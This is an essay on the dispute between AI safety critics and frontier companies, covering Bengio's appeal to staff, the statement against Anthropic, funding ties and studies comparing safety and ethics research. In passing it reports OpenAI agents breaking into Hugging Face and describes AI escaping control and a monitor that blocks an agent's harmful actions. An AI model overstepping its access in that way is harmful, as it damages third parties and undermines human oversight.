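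The main organisations in the group are the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter of 2023, and the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement the same year. Both work mainly on AI safety, so their dispute with the companies is largely within one field.

### Why the power to stop should be public

They argue first that AI companies put more than their own customers at risk. Customers hurt by bad accounting software can switch to another product, but a company that loses control of a very capable AI system could hurt people who have never heard of it. It could even cause human extinction, for which no compensation is possible. In September 2026, Bengio complained in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions".

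Two weeks later he wrote that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." Taken literally, this is too strong, because giving up AI would also have downsides, some of them potentially large. But the argument depends only on a weaker claim, that a company shouldn't accept such a risk on behalf of people who had no say in it.

Competition makes the problem worse. In the CEOInterviews clip *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*, Bengio says of the companies that "even when they're led by people with goodwill, it's a question of survival". A company that holds back a model for three months to test it loses three months of sales and perhaps some customers for good, while any benefit from the extra testing goes to everyone. Its rivals can release their own models in the meantime, so the world may not be safer. If a law made every company wait, none would lose ground to the others.

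Company insiders describe the same pressure. Joe Benton, who worked on Anthropic's safety team until late August, writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition "pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety". Altman calls the rivalry a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and a bad thing, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

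Competition may also determine which safety research gets done. At Davos in 2025, Bengio said companies were pouring resources into AI agents because "That's where they can make the fast buck" (Fortune, 2026). Safety researchers at such a company will mostly study how to keep agents under control, and are less likely to spend years on a different kind of system.

Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to do that. It launched in June 2025 with $30 million, according to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*. LawZero wants to build a model that has no goals and only makes honest predictions about the world. Engineers could supervise an agent by using the model to estimate how likely each proposed action is to cause harm, and blocking the action if the probability is too high.

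LawZero's approach may not work. A model that can accurately predict which plan will succeed is nearly an agent, because someone only has to carry out the plan. LawZero could also finish too late, since the frontier companies have far more computing power and aren't waiting for it. Even so, the project supports Bengio's point about agendas, because a company that makes its money from agents has little reason to fund it.

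The next step in the argument is that a safety team's work makes its company look responsible, which helps it recruit people who would never join a reckless one. Some of those recruits then make the models more capable. Alignment research can also help the company, since a model that does what people ask is easier to sell. A safety team can therefore reduce the danger from each model while helping its employer build the next one sooner, though this doesn't make the research bad.

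Bengio and his allies want public bodies to set limits on AI. He told AFP that AI needs guardrails like those on nuclear arms, with treaties and democratic safeguards (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026). In October he and Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator and for AI breaches to be made public (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

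Even if the companies can't be trusted, governments may not do better, and Bengio's own historical example is discouraging. In 1946 the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control, but the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. Bengio rejects the argument that America must beat China, since he thinks neither country is ready to build such systems safely. That is a good reason for both to stop, but each would still need a way to verify that the other had stopped.

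Governments also have their own interests. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* describes how the White House shut down Anthropic's flagship models in 2026, so a government can evidently stop a frontier company. But it could use the same power for military or political reasons. Public control would work much better if the regulator had to publish its reasons and a court could overrule it.

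The Future of Life Institute has looked for allies outside science. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a March call to keep humans in charge of AI, carries the logos of the institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the AFL-CIO's technology institute. The AFL-CIO had signed the 2023 civil-society letter criticising the Bletchley summit. Unions and people who fear extinction can evidently agree that companies shouldn't decide alone, even if they would give a regulator different priorities.

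### Bengio's appeal to company staff

On 8 October 2026 Bengio published an open letter to the companies' employees, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, in the online publication Transformer. He addresses it to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work" and admits that he used to do what he now accuses them of. Until ChatGPT changed his mind, he told himself for years that catastrophic risks were remote and that other people would find the fixes in time, because he needed to believe it to carry on with work he loved.

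He grants that employees who stay have "vastly more information and resources than the public", but asks them to consider whether they want to join "an effort that may be pushing humanity towards the brink". He thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the goal of releasing the next model. He also writes that the companies have made safety research a lower priority. Outsiders can't easily check this because companies don't have to publish how they divide their staff and computing power.

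Altman and Amodei had also spoken at the Security Council, and Bengio says their speeches were very similar to his. But he is angry that they keep acting as though they had no choice. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic a month earlier, on the "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues who expected the race to continue whatever they did.

Bengio was also openly recruiting, writing that LawZero and groups like it lack time "and people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed CAN$300 million (a little over US$200 million) to LawZero, and he said he had a plan to raise billions more. He therefore has an interest in the departures he is asking for, which he does not hide. The Canadian and German funding is the clearest case so far of governments paying for a safety agenda that no company chose. Anthropic raised about 400 times that amount when it sold shares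 to the public the next month.

### What happens if the careful people leave

The usual reply is that if careful people leave, careless ones will take their places. This argument has some force, since the OpenAI researchers who helped move their company towards regulation in 2026 could do so only because they worked there.

How much an employee achieves by staying depends on their job and on who would replace them. An engineer who makes models more capable speeds up the race, and if she is hard to replace, her departure slows it down. If a monitoring specialist leaves, training continues, and a misbehaving agent that he would have caught may go unnoticed. Bengio's advice therefore seems best for people who build the models and worst for people who monitor them. That weakens his argument, because many of the employees most likely to be persuaded by it probably work on monitoring.

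Researchers who leave the companies can still be useful. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded a non-profit for alignment research, and METR grew out of it. Benton left Anthropic to join METR, whose embedded evaluators work inside the company, so a researcher can give up a company's salary and still study its models. Others left to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. Alexander writes that this refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares.

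Either side can cite Anthropic's history. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI existed. By 2017 he was leading safety work at OpenAI and worrying about an arms race between companies. He hired an ethics adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise money and win. Amodei's side usually lost these arguments, and he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021.

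Their departure produced a company with large safety teams, but it also added a competitor to the race that Amodei had wanted to prevent. Bengio complains that each American company now thinks it must win because only it will use the technology morally. This suggests that a worried employee's choice of where to go next matters at least as much as the decision to leave.

Amodei defends Anthropic with a larger version of the argument for staying. In his September essay, which NPR quotes, he writes that not building the technology "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers" or deprives people of its benefits. He also writes that building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic's "middle way" is to show that a careful company can succeed. This works only if rivals become as careful or governments require them to, and if rivals copy only the success, Anthropic will mostly have sped up the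 race.

Money can make it harder or easier for an employee to resign. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, or nearly $44 million each on average, though individual holdings must vary enormously. Employees who receive their shares over several years have a strong reason to stay and to avoid upsetting investors. But employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading, and those who are already rich can afford to resign.

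### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that the share sale raised more than $81 billion, a record, and valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

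The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, lists the center's more specific charges: Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, in February it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

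On 18 November the organisers displayed 92 names. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted about 430 signatures by the following evening, and the center claimed more than 1,000 by 24 November. That is far fewer than signed the pause letter in 2023, but the mix of signatories is more unusual. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, signed alongside Steven Pinker, a psychologist who has long doubted such predictions. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed alongside three organisers of PauseAI. About a dozen mathematicians, the head of the Authors Guild and a former prime minister of Nepal also signed.

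People known for work on present harms signed too, including Rumman Chowdhury, who formerly led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written with Timnit Gebru against the ideas behind much of AI safety. Hinton and Bengio weren't among the 92 signatories.

The wording helps to explain how so many opponents could sign. It presents the danger of self-improving AI only as something Anthropic warns about, so signatories can read the sentence as a charge of recklessness if they think the danger is real, or of hypocrisy if they think it is nonsense. They don't ask for a pause, a law or a regulator. Their number is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but not that they support Bengio's idea of public control, which Verdon would presumably strongly oppose.

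#### How well the charges hold up

The charge about weakened pledges is the easiest to confirm, although the signatories' word "quietly" is unfair to Anthropic's February change, which the press covered. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said the company was dropping its "veneer of safety". Unlike the Center for AI Safety, she complained that Anthropic's policies had always focused on future catastrophes at the expense of ordinary harms from its current chatbots. In September, after Coxon resigned, Anthropic still cited the amended policy as evidence of its caution and said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

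That could be true of a company that isn't safe. The signatories say they singled out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company", although it was OpenAI's agents that broke into Hugging Face. Benton thinks Anthropic has avoided an equally bad incident partly through luck, but he also writes that the problem isn't one particular company. A campaign against the company that talks most about danger could lead other companies to talk about it less.

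The closest Anthropic came to replying was the next day, when Amodei answered critics of the share sale in general at the stock exchange. He promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and release, and said, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure." He also said investors' money would make it easier for the company to do the right thing.

Investors can't enforce that promise, and it is doubtful whether anyone else can do so well. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, appoints four of the company's seven directors. But the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and win a majority of the shareholders' votes. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could combine to neutralise the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model. Bengio wants someone outside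 the company to make that kind of decision.

### Who pays the independent critics

None of these critics works for a frontier company, but many come from the same small circle as the people they criticise. Much of that circle belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers will do the most good. Its members were early both to take existential risk from AI seriously and to invest in Anthropic.

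| Person | Role in the movement or in AI safety | Tie to Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founded the Future of Life Institute | Led the first funding round, in 2021 |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Main donor behind Open Philanthropy | Invested in the first round |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | Major donor until his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed | Led the second round, in 2022 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Former co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy | Joined in 2025; married to Daniela Amodei, its president |

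These ties haven't kept everyone quiet. Three senior figures at the Future of Life Institute signed the statement against a company that the institute's co-founder had helped to launch. The Center for AI Safety organised that statement even though Moskovitz had largely funded its Open Philanthropy grants. Either such donors don't expect loyalty, or the center became bolder after Open Philanthropy's "exit grant" of October 2023. Silence would be better evidence of influence than criticism, but it is much harder to find because organisations that decide not to criticise Anthropic don't usually announce it.

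Some people who are independent of Anthropic still have ties to other AI companies. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, has advised Elon Musk's company xAI on safety for a salary of one dollar. Igor Babuschkin, who signed the statement, co-founded xAI, and another signatory, Thomas Wolf, co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts open models that compete with Anthropic's. They may all be right about Anthropic, but some of them would gain if their views persuaded its customers.

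*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), published the day after the statement, argued that effective altruism had grown too close to AI companies and was "too open to handing the future to AI". Williams wants humanists to take the lead instead. His essay appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that the Center for AI Safety launched in 2025 and that also publishes Hendrycks's attacks on utilitarians at AI companies. The essay is therefore better read as part of a split among people who fear catastrophe than as criticism from outside.

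Critics further away make a similar accusation. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects its share sale to send the movement billions of dollars. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. The ties are real, but they don't show that Anthropic bought the movement. Amodei shared the movement's fears years before Anthropic existed, so the movement may have influenced the company more than the reverse.

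### What the founders' pledge could do

That could change as Anthropic's founders give their money away. All seven have pledged to donate 80 percent of their equity, Fortune reported in October in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion after the share sale, so together they held over $140 billion. At that price, the pledge would cover at least $112 billion.

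The pledge specifies what share will be donated but not which causes will receive it. Money spent on malaria nets, for example, would have no effect on AI research. If 1 percent of the total went to AI safety, the field would get about $1.1 billion. That is roughly a hundred times what the Center for AI Safety received from Open Philanthropy's three known grants in 2022 and 2023, and five times what Canada and Germany have promised LawZero.

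Money on this scale could influence the agenda without any donor giving orders. A young researcher choosing a topic would know which ones the largest funders like. Founders who believe in building AI carefully may sincerely prefer research on making powerful models safe to research on stopping companies from building them. Foundations that kept Anthropic shares would also grow richer as the company did, so a grantee that found a serious problem with Anthropic's models could reduce the value of its own funding. METR already refuses payment from Anthropic, but refusing money from every foundation that a founder had endowed would be much harder.

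The founders could avoid some of this by giving to funds whose trustees they don't choose and requiring those funds to sell the shares quickly. Public agencies could also hand out part of the money, which would fit Bengio's argument, though agencies may be wary of a gift from a company they might have to regulate. The founders could keep control of Anthropic either way, because their joint company holds a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything except the board seats the trust fills. They keep that share even after giving away the 80 percent.

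## Whether the split follows employers or research traditions

Critics and defenders of the AI companies both tend to attribute the dispute to who employs or pays whom. Other researchers think it comes mainly from two research traditions with different methods, conferences and founding texts. If they are right, a safety professor and an ethics professor at the same university would disagree about priorities for much the same reasons as Anthropic and DAIR. The two fields might also share an agenda if their members worked together more.

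Their aims do overlap. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) considers a simple definition, under which AI safety includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Buolamwini and Gebru's face-analysis study would then count, although safety researchers don't usually talk about their field so broadly. Häggström, a mathematician who has worked mainly on the safety side, calls the difference between the fields "mostly one of emphasis" in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024).

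Bender (2023), in *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*, rejects this picture. Journalists had asked her about a schism between the two fields, which implies that they were once united. She is right that they weren't, since they have separate origins, but two groups can cooperate without having been united before. Her deeper objection is that one field studies real harms while the other indulges in fantasies, which joint work could not fix if it were true.

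Researchers in general seem less divided than Bender's views suggest. Bo and colleagues asked 93 respondents to rate four risks, including biased decisions, loss of skills and human extinction. Technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers largely agreed on how serious each risk was, and respondents overall put biased decisions and extinction in the more serious half. Seventy-seven respondents said they worked in more than one area. However, Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which exists to bring the two fields together, so their sample probably underrepresents people who are hostile to the other field.

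### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that safety and ethics researchers mostly write papers with others in their own field. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025, kept those that used at least one of 216 keywords typical of safety or ethics, and had a language model discard irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 used only safety keywords, 2,959 used only ethics keywords and 609 used both. In a network linking people who had written a paper together, 83.1 percent of the links stayed within one field.

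In an invented network, Ana, Ben and Cleo study safety, and Dev, Eve and Femi study ethics. Each has written a paper with both colleagues in their own field, which makes six links, and a paper by Cleo and Dev adds a seventh. Six of the seven links, or 86 percent, are within a field. If we count only the links that involve a safety researcher, the share falls to three out of four, or 75 percent, because the link between Cleo and Dev counts against both fields. Roytburg and Miller's separate figures, 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics, are lower than their overall figure for the same reason.

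A high percentage of co-authorships within a field doesn't necessarily mean that researchers prefer their own field. If nine safety researchers and one ethics researcher chose co-authors at random, about 80 percent of links would still stay within one field, because 36 of the 45 possible pairs consist of two safety researchers.

To deal with this problem, Roytburg and Miller kept the links fixed and randomly reassigned the safety and ethics labels a thousand times. In the six-person network, random labels would put an average of 40 percent of links within one field. The real fields are similar in size, so chance should put about half of the links within one field. The observed figure of 83.1 percent was far higher than in the shuffled networks, which is good evidence that researchers mostly write with people in their own field.

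The 83.1 percent figure may still overstate the separation. Roytburg and Miller included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and they classed 51 percent of them as mixed because their papers used keywords from both lists. But the three percentages fit together exactly if every link joins two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each, leaving none for a mixed group. The calculation seems to either leave out the mixed authors or assign each of them to the nearer field. Either choice would hide many of the people who work in both.

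Some of those people may not really work in both fields, though. The safety list includes "explainability" and the ethics list includes "transparency", so an author could count as mixed after writing two papers on much the same subject.

Roytburg and Miller also report that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields, and conclude that these connections are fragile. Their detailed results are about authors rather than papers. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and found that 88.1 percent of these chains ran through the best-connected 5 percent of authors. With the "safety" and "ethics" labels shuffled, the figure was 86.4 percent. Almost all of this concentration would therefore exist even if the labels were meaningless, because a few people in any large research network write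 with many others.

AI ethics also looks like a scattered field with many small groups, which may explain part of the distance they found between it and AI safety. Chains of co-authors connected 16.9 percent of safety-ethics pairs within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random. Such chains connected 23.6 percent of pairs in which both people studied safety, but only 15.0 percent of pairs in which both studied ethics. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly less likely to be connected in this way to another randomly chosen ethics researcher than to a safety researcher.

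### How each field writes about the other

Researchers can read and argue with people they never co-author papers with. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore examined how safety and ethics researchers wrote about each other's field in 3,555 papers. They published the study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, in March 2026 and revised it in October.

They scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measures how seriously a paper takes up the other field's positions. Integration measures how far it combines the two fields' concerns. A paper gets 3 for integration if it shows that a problem belongs to both fields, and 4 if it develops a joint framing, method or proposal. Counting 3 and 4 as high and 1 and 2 as low on each scale gives four modes.

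| Mode | Engagement | Integration | What the paper does | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Leaves the other field out or mentions it in passing | 95.4% of the total |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | Sets both fields' concerns side by side without examining the other's positions | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | Works on a shared problem and takes both fields' arguments seriously | 59 |
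| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Rejects the other field's way of seeing the problem | 32 |

The public quarrel hardly appears in the research literature. Fewer than one paper in a hundred confronts the other field, and 75 percent of ethics papers and 60 percent of safety papers never refer to it. Ethics accounts for 26 of the 32 confrontational papers, and safety for 38 of the 59 papers that bridge the two fields. Häggström expected equal hostility from both sides when he planned his essay, but found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from ethics.

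A paper that corrects an error in a fairness formula has no reason to discuss whether future systems will deceive their operators, so the 95.4 percent figure shouldn't be read as a measure of estrangement. Most papers in any two neighbouring fields probably don't engage with the other field, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't compare safety and ethics with another pair of fields. That comparison would provide a baseline, as Roytburg and Miller's shuffled labels do.

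The exact counts are also uncertain because a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, scored the papers. It used each paper's title and abstract, and the full text for all but 19. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used four-value scales so that the model couldn't default to a middle score in unclear cases. They then scored 272 papers themselves and compared their scores with the model's. Agreement was mediocre, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

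Where the checkers disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and changed their own scores if convinced. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these higher figures are weaker evidence of the model's accuracy because its reasons had influenced the checkers' scores. The check also covered only 100 of the roughly 3,370 papers in the disengaged group. If the model had wrongly put just 3 percent of that group there, about 100 more papers would belong with the 163 in the other three modes. Most papers would still be disengaged from the other field, but the difference between 59 and 72 is too small to rely on given this possible error.

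### The problems they already share

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think researchers should begin with problems that both fields already study, without first trying to settle their philosophical differences. One such problem is how to explain what a model does. An ethics researcher may want an explanation that a rejected loan applicant can act on, while a safety researcher may want to find out whether a model's stated reasoning matches what happens inside it. Both use some of the same techniques, such as changing one feature of the input to see whether the answer changes.

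Researchers in both fields have also complained that a test can produce an impressive score without measuring the right thing. Ethics researchers have pointed out that many benchmarks never clearly define what they measure. Safety researchers trying to detect whether a model represented a statement as true found that their method might only be detecting whether the sentence contained a negation.

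Safety and ethics research meet most directly over human values. Safety researchers have developed ways to train a model on people's preferences, but someone has to decide whose preferences to use, and that is a standard question in ethics. About a quarter of bridging papers and more than a third of confronting papers deal with learning such preferences, compared with a tenth of disengaged papers. Some confronting papers question whether anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target for a model.

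Joint work seems most necessary where one field's safeguard causes harm that the other field studies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier findings that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model's predictions against marginalised groups. Somebody has to measure both toxicity and bias in such cases, because a team that tracked only toxicity would record an improvement, and one that tracked only bias might not know why the model had got worse.

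So far, bridging papers mostly avoid engineering. None of the 59 deals with robustness (how well a model withstands attacks and unexpected inputs), while about a fifth of disengaged papers do. Bridging papers also mention discrimination as a harm more often than disengaged papers, but seem less likely to offer a method for reducing unfairness. They concentrate on values and governance, where safety and ethics researchers may find it easier to agree on terms, although shared solutions are harder to test.

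### Why the divide could still come from employers

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo work for Google, while Dev, Eve and Femi work at universities. If we label the six by employer, 86 percent of the links again stay within a group. We can't tell from the network whether people work together because they share a field or an employer. To find out, we would have to look at the collaborators of enough people like Margaret Mitchell, who studied ethics at a company, and Stuart Russell, who studies safety at a university.

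Neither study sorts papers by employer or funder. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this, and add that private funding, lobbying and similar influences may be the main causes of confrontation between the fields. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, which goes further than their evidence allows. Co-authorship data can't show whether two people don't write together because they have never met, because their managers would disapprove, or because each thinks the other is wrong.

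Both studies probably also miss a lot of company research. Roytburg and Miller left out companies' technical reports and preprints (papers posted online before peer review). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their collection may not reflect arguments on social media or on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where safety researchers discuss their work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside academia, so a study of conference papers will cover only part of it.

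Roytburg and Miller had no outside funding. The other study has a coauthor who is also affiliated with Google DeepMind, and Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of a former Google chief executive, partly funded Kasirzadeh's work. That study's data and code are public, so critics can check its counts. The affiliation matters more for its recommendation, since a company might prefer critics who look for common ground.

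Some evidence suggests that the split follows research traditions rather than employers. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) study online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that together these sustain a single community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members work across the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. The study opens with an imagined student who reads *Superintelligence* in a university club, goes to work for a company that builds language models, and still spends her evenings reading safety papers on the same forums.

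*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a conference abstract from August 2026, reports a similar pattern in a map of AI safety collaborations, where individual researchers with mixed credentials connect universities with companies. Within AI safety, employment doesn't seem to be much of a barrier to collaboration. But easy movement between universities and companies may spread the companies' priorities among academics. Ahmed and colleagues note that money also helped build the community, including grants from a fund tied to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. They did not study AI ethics in the same depth, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that comparable research on it is largely lacking.

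People with the same employer can disagree along these lines, and one side's priorities can prevail without any company interfering. A doctoral student told Bo and colleagues that their adviser cared only about improving benchmark scores and achieving AGI. The student planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research.

### Objections to a shared agenda

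Roytburg and Miller want the fields to develop common benchmarks, such as one that requires a model to both resist attempts to get around its safeguards and treat groups fairly. They also want conferences to require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both sides. These proposals are practical, but a common benchmark would have to adopt one definition of fairness, and the main definitions can conflict. Its designers would be settling an argument that ethics researchers have good reason to keep open.

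Some would keep the fields apart because separate groups notice different problems. Buolamwini and Gebru found flaws in face-analysis software without a theory of superintelligence, and safety researchers began work on scalable oversight before any AI system needed it. If everyone had judged importance the same way, at least one of these projects might have looked like a waste of time. AI safety already has a similar problem within its own field. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws a warning about intellectual monoculture from Ahmed and colleagues' study, and proposes that safety researchers document their claims so that outsiders can challenge them. Outsiders can do this better if they haven't been trained to think the same way.

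A merged funding programme could also easily end up as a safety programme with a few ethics projects attached, because the safety side is richer. Even IASEAI, which was founded to unite the fields, seems to have difficulty bringing them together. At its 2026 conference, one of Bo and colleagues' interviewees thought that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another said the attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year". These are two people's impressions of one event, but Roytburg and Miller, who presented their study there and admire the association, also noticed that its call for papers tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

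Ethics researchers who already distrust the companies have a further reason to keep their own venues. Ahmed and colleagues' study appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday. Its editors, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, argued that the power and wealth of "a small cohort of industrialists" appear to limit what mainstream computer science publications can print. Their claim would be hard to prove, because there is no record of the articles that researchers were afraid to submit. Still, a journal outside computer science costs little to run and can publish such articles.

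None of these objections rules out joint work on particular problems. An ethics researcher can help test whether a toxicity filter harms a minority group without accepting that extinction is the most important risk, and each field can keep its own conferences and grants. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves accept that some disagreements are legitimate and that bridging the two fields could weaken AI governance by blurring those disagreements.

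Joint research might not settle the dispute over open models, which was already under way in 2023. Safety and ethics researchers could study together how much misuse each kind of release leads to and who loses access when a company keeps its model closed. They might agree on all the findings and still disagree about whether to release a model, because safety researchers tend to put more weight on misuse and ethics researchers on who controls the technology.

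## Whether company money and employment change what is studied

The researchers who mapped AI safety and AI ethics did not sort papers by employer or funder, so their maps can't show whether companies affect what people study. Other researchers have counted grants, jobs, sponsorships and topics, but most of this work is about social media or computer science in general, and little of it is about AI safety and ethics. It shows fairly well that people with ties to companies study somewhat different things, though the reasons are harder to establish.

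### How a company can influence research without fraud

In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) list ways a technology company can influence what scientists learn about its products. All four are academics arguing for reform, and most of their examples come from social media, especially Meta and X. They emphasise that these methods don't typically involve fraud. A company can use them all without anyone faking a result, so checking papers for errors won't reveal the influence.

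A company can keep its own findings secret. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on the risks its apps and virtual-reality headsets posed to children. They also said that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data about children who used the headsets. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. If the lawyers did give that advice, it may have mattered more than any deletions, because it would have prevented some findings from being made at all.

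Publishing only favorable results has a similar effect. Facebook employees reported in a paper that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several key accounts at once. The company acted during a surge of hate speech in 2020 that later subsided on all platforms, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study in which a measure against hate speech failed. A company that tried ten measures and published only the one that worked would look much better at fighting hate speech than it was, even if every number in the paper were correct.

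The design of a study can also favour one answer. Meta and outside academics studied people who stopped using the platform around the 2020 US election, and found a 2.6 percent reduction in votes for Donald Trump. The p-value, meaning the chance of a difference at least this large if leaving had no effect, was 0.015. Because the researchers had tested many outcomes, they adjusted this figure to 0.076, which is above the usual limit of 0.05, and treated the result as not significant. The adjustment is good practice, since about one in twenty tests will fall below 0.05 by luck even when there is no effect. But Meta had used a limit of 0.1 in a study of its platform's benefits for well-being, and even the adjusted result would have counted as an effect under that limit.

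Companies can change what a field believes by funding scholars who already agree with them, even if no scientist changes their mind or does bad work. This is called industrial selection. In cardiology, drug companies funded and promoted scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective, and many of those scientists rose to prominence.

A company can also fund research into other causes of a harm, a practice known as industrial distraction. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or helped with studies of labels and prompts that discourage people from sharing undesirable posts. Such studies can be useful, but they treat misinformation as a mistake by users and don't examine how far the platform's own algorithm spreads it.

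Researchers who take no company money may still need company data. X told some academics to delete all the data they had or pay $42,000 a month. Accidental errors in company data can damage research as much as threats like this. Scholars waited almost two years for Meta's data under a programme called Social Science One, and learned only after producing several papers that the data left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues saw no sign that Meta had done this deliberately, but the scholars had no other data to check it against.

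Bak-Coleman and colleagues also apply their argument to AI, but they give few cases. One is Gebru's departure from Google, which they describe as a firing without mentioning that Google disputes this. Some of the methods would probably work less well for an AI company, because anybody can put questions to a chatbot, whereas outsiders have rarely been able to see what a social media platform shows its users. Bias is therefore harder to hide in a chatbot than in a news feed, though a chatbot's effects on its users over months or years are much easier to hide.

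### Topics in social media research

The same four academics then looked for these effects in published work. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. They checked whether any author had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken money from one of these companies or collaborated with its staff in the previous three to five years, depending on the journal's disclosure rules.

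They found such a tie for 49 percent of the papers, but one was visible to readers in only 20 percent. Among the 227 papers whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a tie.

The 49 percent figure counts every paper with at least one author who had a company tie. Only 21 percent of the 1,210 authors had one, so the figure doesn't show that companies backed half the research. If authors had teamed up at random, a paper with three authors would have had a 51 percent chance of including at least one with a tie. However, the study probably missed some ties. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues read the CVs of academics who had edited the papers, they found that public sources revealed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded those academics.

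To compare topics, they sorted papers that cited the same earlier work into five groups: misinformation sharing, platform dynamics, mental health, social network analysis and political behaviour. If company ties were unrelated to topic, about half the papers in each group would have had them. This was roughly true of mental health, social network analysis and political behaviour. Ties were more common than expected in research on misinformation sharing, which often involved experiments on people who share false headlines. They were scarce in research on platform dynamics, the group most likely to reveal harm from the platforms.

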